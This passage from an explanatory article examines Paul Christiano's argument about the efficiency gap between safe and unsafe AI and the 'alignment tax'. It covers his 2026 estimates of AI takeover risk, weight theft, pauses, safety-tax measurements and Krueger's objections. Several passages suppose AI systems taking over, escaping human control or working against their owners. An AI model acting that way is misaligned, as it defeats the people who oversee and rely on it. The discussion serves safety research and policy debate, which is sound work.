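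The leading developers appear to be no more than months apart. US officials restricted Anthropic's models because of their capabilities, and within about two months restricted GPT-5.6 because its capabilities were similar. This measure is rough because it leaves out models that the companies keep to themselves. If the leader is two months ahead, it could handle a tenfold gap only if it needed less than a week to reach a decisive position, while at 90% efficiency it could take up to 18 months. A two-month lead therefore helps with small gaps but is almost useless for large ones, unless progress is extraordinarily fast. Chinese developers are also catching up, with models that anybody can download and run, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

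Christiano thought such fast progress was unlikely, and he was "somewhat skeptical" that a takeover by an early project was feasible or desirable. Even a successful takeover would leave everyone else dependent on the good intentions of whoever ran the project.

### Christiano's views in November 2026

Christiano returned to these questions when he gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual series on AI risk, in Toronto on 9–11 November 2026. In the first lecture, he said there was a high risk that AI systems would take over within three years. By this he meant that humans who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. According to Wells's *Driverless* (2026), he considers the chance "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hopes governments will slow development, but thinks the risk would still be exceptionally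 high.

Christiano gave shorter-term odds in an interview that Patel published as *Paul Christiano* (2026) on 16 November. He put the chance of superintelligence (AI much better than humans at almost everything) within a year at about one in three, unless developers slow down. He put the risk of a takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go at full speed. Like the essay's estimates, these are personal judgements, but they have dates, so others can soon check some of them. Christiano was speaking as a private citizen, not for the OpenAI Foundation.

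He worries most that AI will increasingly automate AI research, so that each generation of models speeds up work on the next. He expects that people will need to slow this process down, and thinks poor security could prevent them. If the leading company built a very powerful model but delayed using it on safety grounds, China or another rival could steal the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or its training methods. The rival would then have the same capabilities without the delay, and the leader would have to hurry even if it saw its own models going wrong. In the formula above, theft reduces *L* to almost nothing, however far ahead the leader was.

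For this reason, Christiano argues that companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. If they pause before they have built the most dangerous systems, thieves will have less to steal. Amodei agrees that development should slow but considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, as Mowshowitz explained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), and wants tighter controls on chip exports to preserve its lead. Much therefore depends on how much of a lead would remain after a theft. Export controls would still limit how many copies of a stolen model a rival could run, but they can't make stolen secrets secret again.

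The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) that, apart from the timing, Christiano's view is remarkably close to the one he might have given in 2016. This is largely right. Christiano still thinks that competition makes it hard to slow down alone and that people could lose control as AI takes over more of the work. He also hasn't adopted the postscript's scenario, since a transition within a year is much slower than one within days or weeks, and the world is already paying attention.

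However, Christiano's view of what fast progress means for a leader has changed. In the postscript, he writes that fast progress gives the first developer a chance to win with inefficient but safe AI. In 2026, he expects it to make a leader's position more precarious, because a rival could steal the decisive technology while its developer was still trying to make it safe.

Christiano is also asking for more coordination than he once thought likely. He told Patel that no current approach to alignment has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. If he is right, there may be no safe version yet, even an inefficient one, and the only safe choice for now is to do without superintelligence. The gap is then the whole difference between superintelligence and the best AI that people can control, which could be far more than tenfold. A short pause gives up much less than that,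 but the loss grows with every month that somebody else keeps going. Christiano hopes that AI systems will help to solve alignment while they are speeding up research, but developers would have to slow down for long enough to use and check that help.

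## How to divide effort between technical and social work

Christiano judges a technical advance by how much it raises the chance that society copes with the remaining efficiency gap between safe and unsafe AI. By this standard, he thinks raising the efficiency of safe AI from 10% to 90% achieves more than raising it from 1% to 10%, or from 0.001% to 1%. He sees no need to focus on the last step to 100%.

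Christiano gives no figures for these chances, so the ones in this table are invented. The last two columns are for the case where someone also makes progress on social solutions, for example by getting governments to restrict unsafe AI.

| Efficiency of safe AI | Chance that society copes | Chance with better social solutions | Gain from social work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 3% | 1 point |
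| 10% | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| 90% | 70% | 85% | 15 points |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | none |

Without the social work, going from 1% to 10% adds 3 points, going from 10% to 90% adds 65, and going from 90% to 100% adds 30. The first two steps are about equally large as engineering improvements, since one makes safe AI ten times cheaper and the other nine times. The first adds so little because society will probably still fail at 10%. All possible progress below 1% adds at most 2 points.

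These figures support Christiano's advice to aim high better than his advice that 90% is enough. The last step, from 90% to 100% efficiency, adds nearly half as much to society's chance of success as the step before it. It matters little only if that chance is already high at 90% efficiency or if the step takes a great deal of effort. If the chance were already 95%, the last step would add just 5 points. Christiano says only that the chance is "good", so the last step could still be well worth taking.

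Social work adds the most when technical work reaches 90% efficiency. It adds very little at 1%, where the gap is nearly impossible to manage, and nothing at 100%, where there is no gap. Anyone deciding whether to do social work therefore has to guess how far technical work will get. If 10% and 90% seem equally likely, social work is worth 10 points on average.

Each kind of work also changes the value of the other. With better social solutions, improving the technical solution from 10% to 90% adds 75 points instead of 65, but improving it from 90% to 100% adds only 15 instead of 30. So better coordination and a good technical solution reinforce each other, but a perfect technical solution makes that coordination unnecessary.

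### The all-or-nothing view

Some people think this middle ground doesn't exist. They think technical work will either solve the problem or fail completely, so social work is a waste of time. In the table's terms, safe AI will end up at either 1% or 100% efficiency. If the two outcomes are equally likely, social work adds half a point.

In the Arbital copy of the essay, Christiano says he doesn't think technical solutions are "so clearly bimodal" that people will be "either doomed or have no problem at all". He also rejects the opposite view, that social solutions are robust enough to make a very good technical solution unnecessary, and says he is surprised by how often he encounters it.

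Christiano could have added that the all-or-nothing view conflates how safe AI systems are with how much the safe ones cost. Even if every system turns out almost wholly safe or almost wholly unsafe, a perfectly loyal one could still be twice as expensive as its rivals, perhaps because its developers have to spend so much on testing it.

A modest chance of an outcome between the two extremes is enough to justify social work. If there is a one-in-five chance that safe AI ends up at 90% efficiency, for example, social work is worth at least 3 points. Uncertainty about which extreme will come true doesn't justify it, because social work adds almost nothing at either.

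### How hard each step is

Christiano compares the benefits of each step but not the difficulty. With the invented chances, going from 10% to 90% brings about 22 times the benefit of going from 1% to 10%, so it is the better use of effort unless it is more than 22 times as hard. It may well be that hard, because closer human supervision might be enough to reach 10%, while 90% might require a discovery that nobody knows how to make.

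His advice holds even under quite pessimistic assumptions, though. Suppose safe AI is at 1% and researchers can choose between a project that is sure to reach 10% and one that will either reach 90% or achieve nothing. The first is worth 3 points and the second is worth 68 if it succeeds, so the second is the better choice even if it has only a 5% chance of success. The advice fails only if reaching 90% is close to impossible.

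Wei Dai expected aligned AI to be more complex than unaligned AI, and so more expensive to design, code, maintain and protect. For example, a system that answers to a human controller is harder to secure than one whose only goal is to make paperclips. Developers would also risk losing an aligned system's alignment every time they improved it. Dai was more pessimistic than both Christiano, who wanted to find equally powerful aligned versions of whatever methods the AI industry was using, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit where several researchers hoped to design aligned AI from first principles. He made his argument in a discussion under a post by the researcher Jessica Taylor, who was trying to explain why Christiano and MIRI disagreed.

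Christiano replied that he expected alignment to take extra work, but hoped this work would be "sublinear", meaning it would grow more slowly than the project as a whole. For instance, if alignment adds a fixed $1 billion, it doubles the cost of a $1 billion system but adds only 1% to the cost of a $100 billion one. If it instead adds a dollar for every dollar spent on the rest, safe AI stays at 50% efficiency however large the project becomes.

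Another commenter thought it obvious that there is a strong trade-off between safety and performance, and was surprised that others didn't. Christiano asked for the best arguments for this view. He granted that aligned systems would cost more to build and run, but he found extra running costs of both 0.1% and 1,000% "quite plausible". Ordinary safety measures often cost a lot, but he was concerned with one failure, in which a system ends up controlling a large share of the world's resources. He didn't think it obvious that preventing this had to be expensive, and he had seen no strong argument that the overhead must be linear.

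Christiano guessed that it would be sublinear, but he admitted that some cases might prove him wrong. One was a machine that builds a model of how people judge translations, then searches for the translation that the model rates highest. He thought it might be impossible to find an equally good safe version of this method, in which case his most ambitious goal could not be achieved.

An extra cost of 0.1% means 99.9% efficiency, and an extra cost of 1,000% means about 9%. According to the table, society would almost certainly cope in the first case and almost certainly fail in the second. This difference is a good reason to do the research, but the argument about marginal value assumes that effort can raise efficiency. If the cost of safe AI depends mostly on how the technology works, researchers may find that 9% is the limit and that further effort is useless.

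Christiano thought that convincing evidence that the problem is hard would still help, because it would give AI researchers a reason to coordinate. Dai doubted this because he expected any such result to cover only a tiny part of the possible designs, so the people who most needed convincing would assume that another design would work. Taylor thought that several years of failed attempts to make competitive aligned systems could be nearly as useful as a proof. Dai's point seems right about any single result, but it is less persuasive against a long record of failure across the methods that companies use.

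Dai wanted people to look for other ways to reduce the risk, especially ways that don't depend on aligned AI being competitive. Christiano largely agreed. He wanted more people to work directly on coordination, and apologised in case he had seemed dismissive of it. He still thought AI control was more valuable for him to work on, partly because of his comparative advantage. The best division of effort for an individual can therefore differ from the best one for the field.

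Christiano also estimated how much the value of technical work falls if humanity will later face other technologies that it can survive only by coordinating. Let *p* be the chance that people learn to coordinate well before dangerous AI arrives, and *q* the chance that they learn before the next such technology. If AI is the last danger, solving AI control adds 1 − *p* to the chance of survival. If another danger follows, it adds only *q* − *p*, because people who still can't coordinate won't survive that danger. With invented values of 20% for *p* and 60% for *q*, the benefit falls from 80 percentage points to 40.

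Christiano argued that the benefit would fall by half at most. This amounts to saying that people who haven't learned to coordinate by the time AI arrives have at least even odds of learning before the next danger. Dai thought those odds were far too high, and that Christiano had shown only that AI could help people coordinate as much as it helped them build destructive technology.

### Paying the alignment tax or reducing it

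Christiano later described the division between technical and social work in different terms. In "Current work in AI alignment", a talk he gave in San Francisco on 29 August 2019, he used "alignment tax" to mean what one gives up by insisting on aligned AI. According to Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax*, this is the term's first recorded use, and Christiano credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI.

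The EA Forum's entry on the *alignment tax* explains that people can either reduce the tax or pay it. Researchers reduce it by improving the kinds of AI that are already easy to align, or by finding ways to align the kinds that already work well. Paying it means persuading individual developers to accept the tax, or helping groups of them accept it together. Reducing the tax corresponds closely to the essay's technical solutions, and paying it to the social ones.

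But the talk's main slide, which Christiano posted in *AI alignment landscape* (2019), has a separate branch for coping with AI's effects on the world, which the essay leaves out. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah commented that policy work therefore has two purposes, to help people bear the tax and to help them handle those effects, and that better coordination often serves both. This qualifies the table's result for 100% efficiency, because even if there is no tax, loyal AI could still put people out of work or make wars more destructive.

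The *alignment tax*, as defined in LessWrong's reference entry, is also broader than the essay's gap because it includes developers' time as well as extra computing and lost performance. The essay compares finished systems, so a safe system that costs no more to run but arrives two years late might seem to have no gap, even though its users will by then be competing with much cheaper systems.

Research also differs from higher running costs because it only has to be paid for once. After someone develops and publishes a safe method, everyone else can copy it, so a single government or charity could pay that part of the tax for the whole industry. Higher running costs fall on every user every time, so they are much more likely to need rules or agreements.

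### What safety training costs current models

Researchers now measure what they call an alignment tax or safety tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses the same comparison for reasoning ability and counts the tax as zero if the score doesn't fall.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured the loss in s1.1-32B, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. They trained two versions of it, each with five passes through 1,000 harmful questions paired with suitable responses. One version learned from DirectRefusal, whose examples contain short, fixed reasoning and a flat refusal. The other learned from SafeChain, whose examples contain long reasoning. The researchers then tested each version on 1,000 new harmful prompts and three mathematics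 and science tests.

| Model | Average score on the three tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than before it learned to reason step by step. SafeChain preserved 89% of the score but only halved the harmful answers.

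Two other models gave different results on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions. With SafeChain, a model derived from DeepSeek's R1 lost only 1 point, but it still gave harmful answers to 42% of the prompts, down from 51%. LIMO32B lost 8 points and gave harmful answers slightly more often than before.

The size of the loss therefore depends heavily on the model and the training data, and researchers are finding ways to reduce it. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one method, which freezes the parts of a model that matter most for reasoning while safety training changes the rest. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that such methods have reduced the loss but that a slight one remains.

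SafeChain's 89% and the 90% efficiency that Christiano asks for measure different things, although the numbers are close. Safety in these experiments means refusing harmful requests, whereas Christiano asks whether users keep control of what a system produces. A model might therefore refuse every dangerous question and still work against its owner.

Test scores also don't measure how much it costs to do the work. If users can recover the lost points by running the model twice, its efficiency is about 50%, but if no amount of extra computing recovers them, the model can't do some of the work at any price. The studies also compare a model with its own earlier version, while Christiano compares a safe system with the cheapest system of any kind. Huang and colleagues spent only 10 to 15 minutes on each round of safety training, with eight chips, so their results are weak evidence of what a leading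 developer could achieve with more effort.

A direct measurement would compare the full cost of using a system that keeps its users in control, including testing, supervision and delay, with the cost of getting the same work from the cheapest system available. Nobody can yet calculate the first cost for the very powerful systems that worry Christiano most, because nobody has shown how to build a safe version of them.

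### Krueger's objection to the word "tax"

The machine learning researcher David Krueger thinks the term "alignment tax" is misleading. "I hate this term", he said in his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety* (2023), because it assumes that a developer can pay the tax and then have an aligned system. He argued that many of the trade-offs concern assurance, or knowing that a system is safe. He was also unimpressed by talk of a "negative alignment tax", where alignment makes a system perform better, because a system can perform better without anyone having more reason to trust it.

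Christiano's main example is keeping a human in the loop. An organisation may take weeks to discuss its results and decide what to do next, while an AI could decide in milliseconds. Suppose the gap is smaller, and an AI takes an hour over each step of a project while people take a week for each review. With a review after every step, the project takes 169 times as long, so its time efficiency is 0.6%. With one review every thousand steps, efficiency rises to 86%, close to his target. But this helps only if people can tell which steps need a review.

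Krueger's objection is a stronger criticism of the word "tax" than of the essay. By Christiano's measure, a system with only a 70% chance of being loyal isn't fully safe, and the resources spent checking it count against its efficiency. The essay can therefore account for the resources needed for assurance, though Christiano doesn't discuss how large that requirement might become.

Krueger also makes a stronger objection to the essay. He describes a "ditch of danger" between AI that is too badly aligned to be useful and AI that people can trust. As alignment improves, systems become useful before they become trustworthy, and developers have a strong incentive to release them because the rest of the world shares the risk.

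In Christiano's model, making an unsafe system somewhat safer can lead people to use it instead of a fully safe one. Suppose a safe system has 50% efficiency, and a fully efficient rival has a safety of 0.3. A selfish user chooses the safe system, which yields 0.5 instead of 0.3. If researchers then raise the rival's safety to 0.8, the user switches to it, and the share of output that goes to ends nobody chose rises from zero to a fifth. The case for technical work is therefore strongest for research that makes safe systems more efficient.

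Krueger concluded that people may have to forgo AI "to a significant extent for a long time" and should start preparing to do so. That would take far stronger coordination than Christiano expected when he wrote the essay.
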